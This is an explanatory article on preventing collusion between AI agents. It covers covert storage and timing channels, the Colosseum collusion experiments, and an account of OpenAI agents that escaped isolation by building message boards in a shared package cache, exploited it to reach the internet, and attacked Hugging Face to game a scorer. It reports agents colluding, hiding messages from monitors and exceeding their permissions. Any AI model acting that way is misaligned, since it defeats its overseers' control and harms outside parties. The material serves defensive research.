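# Preventing collusion between AI agents by architecture

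## Collusion, communication channels and two ways to prevent collusion

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop. It plans a step, carries it out with tools such as a code editor or a web browser, observes the result and repeats. Some companies run several agents together, most often in software development, to divide the work or to have one agent check another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Australian government commissioned, calls a group of agents a multi-agent system if they can affect each other's actions or knowledge.

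A check by a second agent is worth little if the two agents collude, meaning that they cooperate against the people who rely on the check. Several proposals for making advanced AI safe are open to the same problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists adversarial training (one system searches for inputs that make another fail) and scalable oversight (AI systems help people supervise other AI systems) among the methods that rely on a lack of cooperation. A designer can respond with behavioural monitoring, which looks for collusion in what the agents write, compute or do, or with structural prevention, which removes or narrows, before the agents start, the means they would need to collude.

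A hypothetical example helps distinguish the two. At a software company, an author agent writes code changes and a reviewer agent approves or rejects each one. Approved changes go straight into the product, and the company scores both agents by the number of changes that go in each week. A change that skips a slow security check takes less time to write and review, so both scores rise if the reviewer approves it, and the company's customers bear the risk.

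### What collusion needs

Economists and lawyers usually use "collusion" to mean a secret arrangement between parties who ought to compete, such as firms that fix prices. The author and the reviewer are not competitors. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* therefore widens the term to any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, including agents whose interests coincide from the start.

Researchers disagree about how much a definition of collusion should assume about the agents. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) defines collusion as agents sustaining payoffs above those of the Nash equilibrium (the outcome in which no player gains by changing only its own action) while a third party ends up worse off than in that equilibrium. This definition works in a pricing simulation, where the researcher knows everyone's profit. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through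 Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) considers only whether the agents' actions do harm, not their payoffs or intentions, since an agent built on a language model may have no coherent utilities to measure. The second approach suits the code review better, but under it a reviewer that overlooks a flaw can look the same as one that deliberately lets it pass.

Collusion is explicit when agents exchange messages about it. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the testing company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common price levels to rival agents in a business simulation. In tacit collusion, agents coordinate without such messages by observing and responding to one another's actions, as pricing programs can when they see each other's prices.

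Either kind needs a shared gain, a way to agree on a joint plan, and the ability to carry it out. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the conditions under which economists expect collusion to last, and most of them fit these three requirements. High stakes and clear mutual benefits provide the gain. A small group can agree on a plan if its members meet repeatedly and can see each other's behaviour. To carry out the plan over time, the group needs a way to detect cheating, a credible punishment for it, weak outside supervision, and barriers against newcomers.

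Punishment matters most when each party could profit by breaking the deal, as in a price cartel. The author and the reviewer have nothing to gain by breaking theirs. To carry out their plan, they need only the reviewer's power to approve a change alone.

Structural prevention makes collusion harder to plan and to carry out. Removing messages and shared memory makes it harder for the parties to agree. Hiding each party's actions from the other makes it hard to notice when one breaks the agreement. Requiring a second reviewer's approval prevents the first from carrying out the plan alone. These measures usually leave the gain from colluding in place. The company in the example should also stop scoring the reviewer by approvals, but that is a change of incentives, which only works for gains the designer has thought of.

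### The channels between the author and the reviewer

A channel is anything that one agent can change and another can observe. The obvious channel here is direct messages, where the author describes each change and the reviewer writes comments back. Shared memory is another, such as a notebook of past decisions that both agents read before starting work.

Agents can also communicate through shared files, and the contents need not matter. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which an empty file misled a group of agents by accident, without any collusion. One agent made up a contact list, and a second created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence of a real list that had since become corrupt, and they tried to recover it even though people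 repeatedly told them that no list had ever existed.

The state of a shared tool is a less obvious channel. If both agents use the same test server, the author can signal the reviewer by leaving a job running, since the reviewer will find the server busy. The US National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) describes a similar channel, in which one program may not read a directory but may try to delete it. The deletion fails if the directory contains files, so a second program with access to the directory can send one bit per attempt by adding or removing a file. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a channel that uses file locks, in which the sender and receiver take turns opening and closing three files to transmit a stream of bits of any length.

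The reviewer can also send a bit through timing, by rejecting a change after either one minute or ten. In the 1993 guide's example, the sending program uses either a short or a long part of its turn on the processor, and the receiving program reads the bit from how long it has to wait.

Even if the company closes all of these channels, the author still sees which changes end up in the product. It can submit variants, note which ones pass and adjust, which may be enough for tacit collusion.

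The tool and timing examples are covert channels, which Lampson defined as channels "not intended for information transfer at all". Lampson put misuse of storage in a separate category, but later usage calls both covert channels. In a storage channel, one party writes, directly or indirectly, to a place that the other later reads. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, still defines *covert storage channel* in nearly the same words. In a timing channel, the sender varies its use of some resource so that the receiver notices a difference in response time. The National Computer Security Center adds that the two are not fundamentally different in theory. Storage that helps the parties synchronize can replace a clock, and a clock can replace that storage.

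*Time Protection* (2018), a paper on operating systems, distinguishes side channels, which leak information from an unwitting victim, from covert channels in the narrow sense, where a sender and a receiver work together. This cooperation makes covert channels the worst case for how much information can get through. Measurements of accidental leaks may therefore understate how much two colluding agents could pass.

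A shared underlying model is on the list, although it is not strictly a channel. Two agents built on the same model have the same habits from training, so they can make matching choices without exchanging any information. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* explains, in terms of information theory, that correlated decisions need a common source, which can lie in the agents' shared past.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tests this with independent copies of one model that play a game once, without messages or shared memory. In one example, both copies pick option A and earn 3 and 2 points. Players who randomised according to the mixed Nash equilibrium would average only 1.2 each, because they would often pick different options. Different models can also coordinate without communicating. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that language models often coordinate on focal points,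 the options that stand out to everyone, at least as well as people do, but fail when the clue is a subtle cultural one. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), agents coordinated better when they were given the same written principles for coordination in advance. Shared instructions might have some of that effect even if nobody intended it.

These games reward coordination itself. To let a bad change through, the author and the reviewer would also have to recognise the same opportunity and treat the same detail of the code as the signal. That is much harder, but closing communication channels would not prevent it.

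### How much a channel can carry

Designers can often narrow a channel that they cannot close, and its capacity measures how much information it can still carry. Since *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ messages, a choice among *M* alternatives carries at most log₂(*M*) bits. It carries that many only if all the alternatives are equally likely and the receiver never mistakes one for another.

An approve-or-reject verdict has two alternatives and so carries log₂(2) = 1 bit. If the reviewer must add a severity grade from one to five, there are ten combinations and about 3.3 bits. A free-text comment of 200 characters, drawn from 26 letters and the space, has 27²⁰⁰ possible forms, or about 951 bits. Most of those are gibberish and would be noticed at once, but a reviewer writing sensible prose could still choose between two equally natural words at 50 points. Those choices would carry 50 bits, enough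 to spell a ten-letter word at five bits a letter, and the comment would still read normally.

The verdict carries only 1 bit if nothing else about it varies. If the reviewer can answer in any one of 60 distinguishable minutes, there are 120 alternatives, or almost 7 bits. The option to stay silent adds one more alternative. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, lists the channels that remain: the timing of a call, the size of an output, whether the agent makes the call at all, and its choice among several legitimate phrasings. The design narrows them with fixed time windows, padding to a standard length, and templates with fixed fields, but is not guaranteed to remove them completely.

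Small capacities add up, so one bit per verdict becomes 40 bits a day at 40 reviews a day. Noise gives limited protection. As Lampson pointed out, a suitable code gets a message through reliably however faint the effect, as long as it is not zero, although the data rate may be very low. His less demanding alternative to blocking such channels was to bound their capacity and accept some leakage.

A channel's capacity also doesn't measure how much harm it can do. To get the bad change into the product, the reviewer only has to send one bit, "approve", which is the bit the company built the system to receive. A verdict-only format makes it harder for the agents to work out a plan, but it doesn't stop them from carrying out a plan they already have, however they arrived at it.

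### Monitoring compared with structural prevention

Monitoring works only if collusion leaves a trace that the monitor can observe and distinguish from ordinary work. It can take place while the agents run or afterwards. When a monitor fails, it either misses collusion without anyone noticing or raises alarms over innocent behaviour.

There are reasons to doubt each of the assumptions. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) notes that when agents belong to different companies, no company can look inside another's models, which leaves only messages, tool calls and timing to examine, and that each agent can look harmless on its own. Agents can also hide messages inside other messages. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* summarises a 2024 experiment on this by Motwani and colleagues, which used models that are now several generations old. GPT-4 got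 hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, and the weaker GPT-3.5 did so 18% of the time. Success rose when the two communicating models had background knowledge that the overseer lacked.

Detecting collusion from a model's internal activity instead of its words has had mixed results. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports on simple classifiers that perfectly separated colluding from honest agents on the kinds of scheme they were trained on, but did substantially worse on others. Idowu and colleagues add that false alarms are a problem, because agents with similar training will often act alike without colluding. Using the monitor's findings for training is also risky. Reid and colleagues warn that optimising an agent against signs of open collusion gives it an incentive to develop less visible kinds.

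Structural prevention takes effect before the agents do anything, and it doesn't require knowing what collusion looks like. It depends on the designer listing every channel and on the barriers holding. Missing a channel can be worse than a monitor's failure, because people who believe a channel is closed have little reason to watch it. In mid-2026, supposedly isolated agents at OpenAI communicated through a service they could all reach.

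Lampson thought there was unlikely to be a rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Methods have improved since. The 1993 guide describes one called the shared resource matrix. Analysts list the system's operations down the side and its shared variables along the top, then mark which operations read or modify each variable. They follow the indirect effects, then examine every variable that one party can modify and another can read. The result depends on what the analysts work from. For Xenix, a version of Unix, the guide compares a matrix based on the reference manuals with an automated analysis of the source code. The manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another.

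"Structurally absent" is therefore always short for a longer claim, which the designer should write out in full. In the example, the claim might be that the author can affect nothing the reviewer observes except the text of the change. This would cover messages, memory, files, the test server and the time of submission. It would hold provided that the operating system keeps the agents apart, submissions reach the reviewer at fixed times, and neither agent can obtain a tool outside the list. Anyone can then challenge a specific part of the claim. A control in the US government's security catalogue, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, similarly calls for identifying potential covert channels and estimating their maximum bandwidth.

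### Structural measures among the other remedies

Idowu and colleagues sort the ways human institutions deal with collusion into five categories and adapt each to AI agents. The last column of the table below shows how they apply to the code review.

| Category | In human institutions | For the author and the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, exclusion from contracts, prison | Cut both agents' scores or withdraw their tools once a bad approval comes to light |
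| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first cartel member to confess | Reward the agent that first reports the arrangement |
| Monitoring and auditing | Audits, statistical screening of bids | Log comments and tool calls; review a random sample again |
| Market design and structural measures | Sealed bids, limits on signalling | Permit only a verdict; remove common memory; use a different model as reviewer |
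| Governance | Oversight bodies, staff rotation | Put a separate team in charge of the review rules; rotate reviewers |

Sanctions reduce the shared gain from collusion, but somebody has to detect the collusion first. Whistleblowing also targets this gain, but relies on members of the group to report the collusion. *Breaking the Secret* (2026), for example, describes a system in which each agent pays a deposit on joining. The system uses these deposits to reward valid reports, so that a rational agent does better by exposing a collusive scheme than by staying in it. Idowu and colleagues object that an agent may have learned to collude during training without any internal representation of the collusion, in which case it has nothing to report.

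Structural measures avoid both difficulties because they depend on neither detection nor confession. They overlap with governance, though. Idowu and colleagues classify the separation of oversight from operation as governance, but dividing authority also removes an agent's ability to carry out a plan alone, so it is also structural prevention in the sense used here.

The taxonomy is conceptual, with no experiments of its own, but it covers the drawbacks of the remedies. A reviewer that can send only a verdict cannot tell the author what to fix, so the restriction hinders honest cooperation as well as collusion. The remedies can also interfere with each other. For example, an agent with no free-form channel may be unable to report a collusive scheme that it is part of.

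## Auditing agents for collusion: the Colosseum experiments

To measure how well monitoring detects collusion, researchers need tasks for which they know what honest agents would have achieved. Colosseum, a test framework first released in February 2026, has groups of language-model agents divide up work that has a known joint score (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, *COLOSSEUM*, 2026). The researchers give some of the agents a private channel, then compare what those agents write with what they do. Most earlier experiments on AI collusion used competing sellers. In Colosseum, all the agents start with the same assigned goal, and the experiments test whether a few of them drift away from it.

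### The assignment problem and its score

Each Colosseum task is a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Every agent controls one or more decisions, each with a finite list of options. The joint score is the sum of smaller scores, each of which depends on some of the decisions, and the agents try to find the combination of choices with the highest total. The problem is "distributed" because no agent makes all the decisions, and each may hold information that the others lack, such as how costly a job would be for it.

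Suppose agents A, B and C have to divide three jobs at a software company. The table shows how much each agent would add to the joint score by doing each job. The numbers are invented.

| Agent | Fix the payment bug | Write tests | Write documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The group also loses 10 points whenever two agents claim the same job, so each agent should claim a different one. The best assignment gives the bug to A, the tests to B and the documentation to C, which earns 9 + 6 + 4 = 19 points.

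Now suppose that B and C agree in private that B will claim the bug and C the tests. That leaves the documentation for A, and the total is 2 + 8 + 5 = 15. The regret is the loss against the best joint outcome:

regret = 19 − 15 = 4 points, or about 21% of the best score.

B and C together gained 3 points from their deal and A lost 7, so the joint score fell by 4. Nakamura and colleagues call a group of two or more agents Δ-collusive if its choices lower the joint score by at least Δ, which makes this pair Δ-collusive for any Δ up to 4.

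Regret shows how much the whole group lost but not who benefited, so Colosseum also calculates a separate regret for each agent. This is the most the agent could have scored by changing only its own choice, minus what it did score. In the example the penalty for duplicates falls on the group, so an agent's own regret is the highest number in its row minus the number it got. After the deal, A's regret is 7 and the other two have none. The coalition advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus the members' average, here 7 − 0 = 7. Under the best assignment it would have been 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, because B and C would each have given up a higher-scoring job.

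A third quantity, λ, measures how strongly the members care about their private goal. Each agent values (1 − λ) times the joint score plus λ times the coalition's score, so an agent with λ = 0 values only the joint score and one with λ = 1 values only the coalition's. In the example, the honest assignment is worth 19 to the group and 10 to the pair, while the deal is worth 15 and 13, so the pair prefers the deal once λ exceeds 4/7. The auditor uses λ to describe how far a prompt, or the agents' own behaviour, departs from the assigned task, and the models never calculate it.

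Nakamura and colleagues chose this kind of problem because everything happens in one step. An auditor can recalculate the score for any other choice the coalition might have made without running the agents again, and does not have to separate the coalition's effect from delayed consequences. But the auditor cannot use regret, or any other measure based only on harm, to tell a deal from an honest mistake. In practice, the best outcome is often unknown, so the framework uses the result of an ordinary run instead. If three honest agents usually reached only 17 points, the same deal would have a regret of 2.

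### What changed when two agents received a private channel

The main experiments use a task modelled on Jira, a program software teams use to track their work. Six agents with different skills and available hours each choose one job. They first discuss their plans on a shared board, where messages stay visible, and then commit to a choice through a tool call.

In the baseline condition, all six agents see only the shared board. In the control condition, the prompts are the same, but two agents also have a board that the others cannot read. Nobody tells these two to collude or gives them a private goal. In further conditions, the prompt describes the pair as a secret coalition that should maximise its own joint reward, and the harsher versions add instructions to deceive the others. A language model, GPT-4o mini in the first version of the study, reads the messages and rates the evidence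 of collusion from 0 to 5.

The first version tested six models and compared them using ten runs each. Adding the private channel without any instruction to collude raised the judge's ratings for four models and the coalition advantage for four, but the two groups of four only partly overlapped.

| | Coalition advantage rose | Coalition advantage did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge's rating rose** | Direct collusion: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o mini | Attempted collusion: Kimi K2 Instruct, Kimi K2 Thinking |
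| **Judge's rating did not rise** | Hidden collusion: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini | None |

The study has since grown to nineteen models, and Nakamura and colleagues report that most of them show some propensity to collude when given a private channel. They call this emergent collusion because the agents appear to act as if λ were above zero, although their instructions set it to zero.

Some of the messages support that description. In one run, a Kimi K2 Instruct agent privately told its partner that it would claim a programming job on the shared board to push a third agent into testing. Other messages are much more innocent. In the example the researchers chose to illustrate emergent collusion, an agent tells its partner which job it is taking, suggests another that would suit the partner's skills, and asks that they avoid duplicates, as an honest colleague could. The judge's scale also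 makes collusion harder to identify, because a rating of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. Two agents who can talk privately will coordinate more, which could raise the rating, and may clash less over jobs, which could raise their advantage, even if neither intends to harm anyone.

The experiments show that a private channel changes how agents behave towards each other, but it is less certain that the unprompted cases are collusion than that the prompted ones are. Each model's position in the table is also tentative, because each had ten runs.

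### Plans that the agents did not carry out

The two Kimi models fall in the category that Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Their agents discussed favouring each other but then often chose jobs that did not benefit the pair.

One possible explanation is that other agents had already taken the good jobs. To test this, the researchers let the Kimi K2 Instruct pair choose first, but the pair's regret did not fall significantly. This suggests that the pair failed to take better choices that were open to it. Prompts that also demanded deception and manipulation produced a smaller advantage than the simple prompt to maximise the coalition's reward.

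An auditor who checks only outcomes would see no sign of collusion in these runs. But the plan seems to have failed because the models lacked skill, not because the system blocked it, and a more capable model given the same channel might carry it out. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so this result may already be out of date.

### Persuasion, position and network layout

A coalition can also try to influence the agents outside it. Colosseum tests three ways to do this in the Jira task: presenting a poor choice as helpful to the other agent, claiming the authority of an organiser, and offering a supposed favour in return for a concession. The tests used three models and three network layouts. In a complete network every agent can message every other, in a star all messages pass through one central agent, and in the random layout any two agents have a 60% chance of a direct link.

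Persuasion significantly reduced the coalition's regret for all three models in most layouts. Claims of authority and offers of favours were riskier for the colluders because both tended to go after the same attractive job and collide, a problem that subtler misdirection avoided.

In a second task, hospital departments schedule patients and a "provisioner" agent distributes scarce supplies. Coalitions that included the provisioner reliably achieved their aims, whether they wanted to benefit themselves quietly or to damage the whole system. Those made up only of departments often failed, since they could do little except schedule patients badly. Both kinds of coalition had a private channel, so the difference came from what their members controlled.

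The third task, scheduling meetings, shows a benefit of open communication. Colluding agents spread a false claim that a colleague was away all week, across six network layouts: complete, star, a simple line and three types of random network. When all the colluders repeated a claim about the same colleague, belief in it rose roughly in proportion to their number. When each told a different lie, the joint score fell further, but belief often stayed low in the complete and star networks. In those two layouts, every agent is within two steps of every other, so honest agents could check claims with their neighbours. Removing links between agents to prevent collusion may therefore also remove a defence against it.

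A trusted record can replace some of that checking. With GPT-4.1 mini agents, false claims about a colleague's availability succeeded in 8 of 40 cases. When every agent could see an unalterable record of the colleague's real calendar, the false claims succeeded in none of 40 cases, even though the colluders sent about as many false messages as before.

### Reading messages and scoring outcomes

A monitor that reads only messages would have missed the two models in the "hidden" cell and raised an alarm over the two that planned to collude but did not act. Whether the alarm over those two would be false depends on the monitor's purpose. No harm followed, but an operator would probably still want to know that the agents had discussed colluding.

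Scoring outcomes, by contrast, misses plans that came to nothing and can raise an alarm over agents that merely perform badly. It also requires a joint score. In the code review example, the company has no table of the points that each approval should have earned, and customers may take months to discover a flaw. Combining the methods does not remove the problem, because raising an alarm when either one finds something gives more false alarms, while waiting for both to agree gives more misses.

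Even so, monitoring can reduce collusion considerably if it covers the right channel. Nakamura and colleagues instructed pairs of GPT-5.4 mini agents to collude, and had another copy of the same model read their private board and report any coordination to the whole group. Over 40 paired runs, the average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 0.71 to 6.06, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain. The monitor's task was also easy. It did not have to find the private channel, and the agents wrote in plain language. Its instructions were to flag any private agreement about who would do which job, harmful or not, and in an ordinary company that rule would flag a large amount of routine work.

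### Harm spread across several agents

Monitors often examine one agent's record at a time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains formally why this can fail. If a coordinating agent splits a harmful task among several helpers, no single helper's record implies the harm, but the combined records do. A monitor that sees only one helper's record has the same problem as one that reads a single message from a long conversation.

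Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues more generally that safety properties often do not carry over from individual agents to groups. In one of Anderson's cases, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise that the tasks formed a single campaign.

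Collusion can be invisible in any single record even when no agents have divided up a task. *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews* describes a simulation similar to the example of the author and the reviewer, in which agents had an incentive to get code with a hidden backdoor through peer review. Six of the seven models tested submitted impaired code in 35% to 76% of attempts, while GPT-5 did so in at most 10%. Saboteurs from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families asked other saboteurs for reviews 29% to 39% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random choice.

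No single request for a review is suspicious. An auditor needs roughly 140 requests to tell a rate of 30% from one of 20%, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. A real auditor also would not know which agents were the saboteurs, and so would have to look for pairs that choose each other too often. With many agents, some pairs will do so by chance.

Newer detectors compare agents with one another. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* combines readings of several models' internal activity to look for a colluding subgroup whose members the auditor does not know. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) translates each agent's internal activity into concepts, measures how much more a pair of agents has in common with each other than with outsiders, and sums the difference over successive turns. This could reveal collusion over a channel the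 monitor cannot read. However, it requires access to the models' internals, and the agents must be copies of one model so that their concepts are comparable.

### The case for monitoring

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026) found in pre-deployment tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

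Monitoring still has two advantages over structural prevention. First, it restricts the agents little, since they can keep discussing each change freely while the monitor reads their messages. It does use the company's computing time and the attention of whoever handles the alarms. Second, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) points out, detecting worrying behaviour can trigger automatic safeguards or a human review in time to prevent harm.

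Monitoring can also catch activity on a route that nobody thought to close. AISI describes a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. The model tried to reach the institute's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. Only one agent was involved, but blocking a list of known channels would not have stopped it if the list omitted that route. Monitors can miss things too. AISI adjusted its separate monitor for cheating several times to reduce false alarms, and treats the resulting counts as a lower bound.

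After its agents acted against real people during a test, AISI tightened limits on internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for the evaluations in which supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate, according to Anderson.

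## Isolated agents that found a shared service: OpenAI, May to July 2026

OpenAI had no monitors reading the agents' reasoning, so it depended mainly on isolation. It ran each agent in a separate environment with no direct internet access, and in most settings it intended the agents to have no contact with one another. They made contact anyway, through a service OpenAI had provided for installing software. In July 2026, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

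Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI published a technical report and a summary of it, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR and Redwood Research study the risks of advanced AI.

### The intended layout

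Each agent ran in its own container, a software environment with separate files and programs. It typically had a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages of ready-made code. OpenAI set the network rules separately from the container. Some tasks allowed limited browsing and others allowed none.

Packages normally come from public websites, so an agent that downloads them directly needs internet access. To avoid this, OpenAI hosted a copy of Artifactory, a commercial package service, inside its research network. When an agent requested a package, Artifactory, which had internet access for this purpose, downloaded it and cached a copy for later requests. Many of the runs used the same login credential.

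The resulting network was a star, with each container linked to Artifactory but not to the other containers, and Artifactory linked to the internet. OpenAI lists three risks that its network controls addressed: uncontrolled outbound connections, prohibited destinations, and difficulty in tracing a network action to a model. All three concern traffic between an agent and the outside world. The list does not include messages between runs, although every run was connected to the same Artifactory service.

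### Why a package cache is a storage channel

If agent A requests an unusual package, Artifactory stores a copy, and agent B can see from the cache that someone requested it. This makes the cache a storage channel, even if A only wanted the package. Wijk and colleagues found that agents noticed each other's downloads this way before they began to communicate on purpose.

Artifactory was not malfunctioning. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the service is not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate or to prevent them from communicating. Programmers on a team want to see what their colleagues have stored. The service compromised the isolation only because OpenAI gave access to it to agents that were supposed to have no contact with each other.

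The shared resource matrix from the 1993 guide would have exposed the problem quickly. Downloading a package modifies the cache, listing the cache's contents reads it, and every run may do both. The channel also has a large capacity, since a 100-character directory name drawn from a 64-character alphabet can carry 100 × log₂(64) = 600 bits, compared with one bit for an approve-or-reject verdict. Agents later sent whole files by splitting each across hundreds or thousands of such names.

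Stored messages also outlast the agent that writes them, which in effect turned separate runs with separate time limits into one long project. In July, about ten hours after one agent started the main message board, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The first agent passed on its notes, and the second went on to direct hundreds of others.

Because the runs shared a credential, the service could not use it to tell them apart or give each one a private area. Stronger containers would not have closed the route through the service. Even a mathematical proof that the containers were separate would have left it open, unless the proof also covered the service.

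### From the first notes to the rebuild

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a protein database file it could not reach. It thought an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. According to OpenAI, the agent reasoned at the time that this would probably not work. The next day other agents exploring the service found such notes and started adding their own.

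To do this, the agents needed only the credential that OpenAI had issued for installing packages, and they had not exploited any vulnerability. The isolation between agents failed before any security control did, because their ordinary permissions already let them write something that other agents could read.

The notes contributed to later security failures. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the message board. On 26 June they gained administrator rights over the service. Without the board, each agent would have had to find these flaws itself.

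Some people at OpenAI saw parts of this activity. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found several instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to an evaluation in which agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI took Artifactory offline only after the agents' activity overloaded it a week later and made it unavailable.

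Over 5 and 6 July, OpenAI built a new instance of Artifactory. The company removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the parts of the service with the known vulnerability, and restricted the kinds of request that agents could make. The rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect. The leaders responsible for the response did not know that the board existed or understand how much the agents were communicating. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

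### The channel returns

By the afternoon of 8 July, less than three days after the new instance came online, agents had a message board again. In May they had written their notes into files, but this time they wrote them into directory names. The part of the service they used accepted new directories without a credential, so removing the shared credential did not stop them.

OpenAI had fixed the faults that its responders found, which were a route to administrator rights and an exposed credential. Artifactory could still serve as a channel, because every run could change something that the others could see. A designer who starts from the rule "no run may affect what another run observes" would have had to check directory names as well as files, which a designer who starts from the last incident has no particular reason to do.

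The rebuild also did not change the model. OpenAI notes that the agents that created the new board ran on a research model it had trained while the old board was in use. Deleting the messages did not remove whatever the model had learned from finding them. As Section 1 described, two copies of one model can coordinate through their shared past, which here may have included practice at looking for a common place to write.

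Another replacement board, elsewhere in Artifactory, had started about five hours before the one that became popular. Wijk and colleagues describe other places in the service where agents left messages, and some agents exchanged files through outside websites. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication within Artifactory. That figure reflects which channel the agents found convenient. Closing the main board would not necessarily have cut communication by 95%, since the agents had already moved once.

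On 20 July, after discovering the attack, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They then blocked the containers' access to Artifactory and later removed Artifactory from the environment.

### What about 1,200 agents did with it

The July evaluation was ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues report that between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of the agents used the main message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

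Most agents never used the board. But a storage channel can spread from a few users, because each message reveals the channel to the next agent that looks. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted a total of 1,188 messages.

The agents shared the goal of getting the automated scorer to pass them on tasks they could not solve. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked, but OpenAI says the attack did not improve their scores. Collusion can therefore do harm even when the colluders are wrong about what they will gain.

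Wijk and colleagues did not notice any free-riding, although cartel theory would predict some, since an agent could read the board and contribute nothing. Agents shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own task. Some agents near the end of their budget ran experiments that would probably ruin their own run so that the others could learn from the result, though recruiters sometimes put considerable pressure on them. The group cooperated without a way to punish defectors, so designers cannot count on the lack of one to prevent collusion.

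The agents' scruples did little to hold the group back. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it, some perhaps only briefly. They often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few refused on ethical grounds.

### The role of unsolvable tasks

OpenAI found that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this set. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

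(0.93 ÷ 198) / (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. The agents were more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them reason. An agent that cannot finish and does not stop will eventually try everything it can reach, including the package service.

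The first note in May fits the same pattern, since the agent that wrote it lacked a file the task required. Broken tasks gave agents a reason to search and a shared problem. OpenAI plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. That would remove some of the agents' reason to get around their isolation, but it depends on finding the broken tasks, and OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task in May either.

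### Why the agents looked for one another

The agents explored because their tasks were hard, but OpenAI says training was part of the reason so many responded to an unfamiliar agent's note by joining in. OpenAI teaches its models to divide work among a few subagents, which exchange information through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised a substitute.

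The communication usually began when an agent wrote a note into a shared system as a form of memory, or to test what the system did. Another agent would find the note, infer that others were present, and realise it could write back. Some of these runs earned a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed one training run, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply.

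This is plausible, but the evidence comes from looking back at a training run, not from comparing the model with one that never had the tool. An agent could also get the idea of leaving a note from the human writing it was trained on. A researcher gave Wijk and colleagues a similar explanation, but testing it was outside the scope of their investigation.

If the explanation is right, models that have learned to cooperate through one channel may look for another when a designer closes it. OpenAI is unlikely to stop teaching cooperation, because agents that share information can get more done. It could instead train models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.

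### The structural remedies

OpenAI's plan combines changes to the environment with more monitoring. The right-hand column below considers each measure against the message board of July 2026.

| Measure | Kind | Likely effect on the message board |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate, restrict or replace the services that runs can reach | Structural | Closes the channel if runs no longer share anything they can change |
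| Two independent layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster of computers | Structural | Little, as long as both layers permit a shared package service |
| Run high-risk code in virtual machines | Structural | Little, because the service is outside the machine |
| Monitor reasoning and tool use in training and evaluations | Monitoring | Could reveal the first notes, but not prevent them |
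| Page staff at any hour and pause the run unless they can show a false alarm | Monitoring | Could limit how long the board operates |

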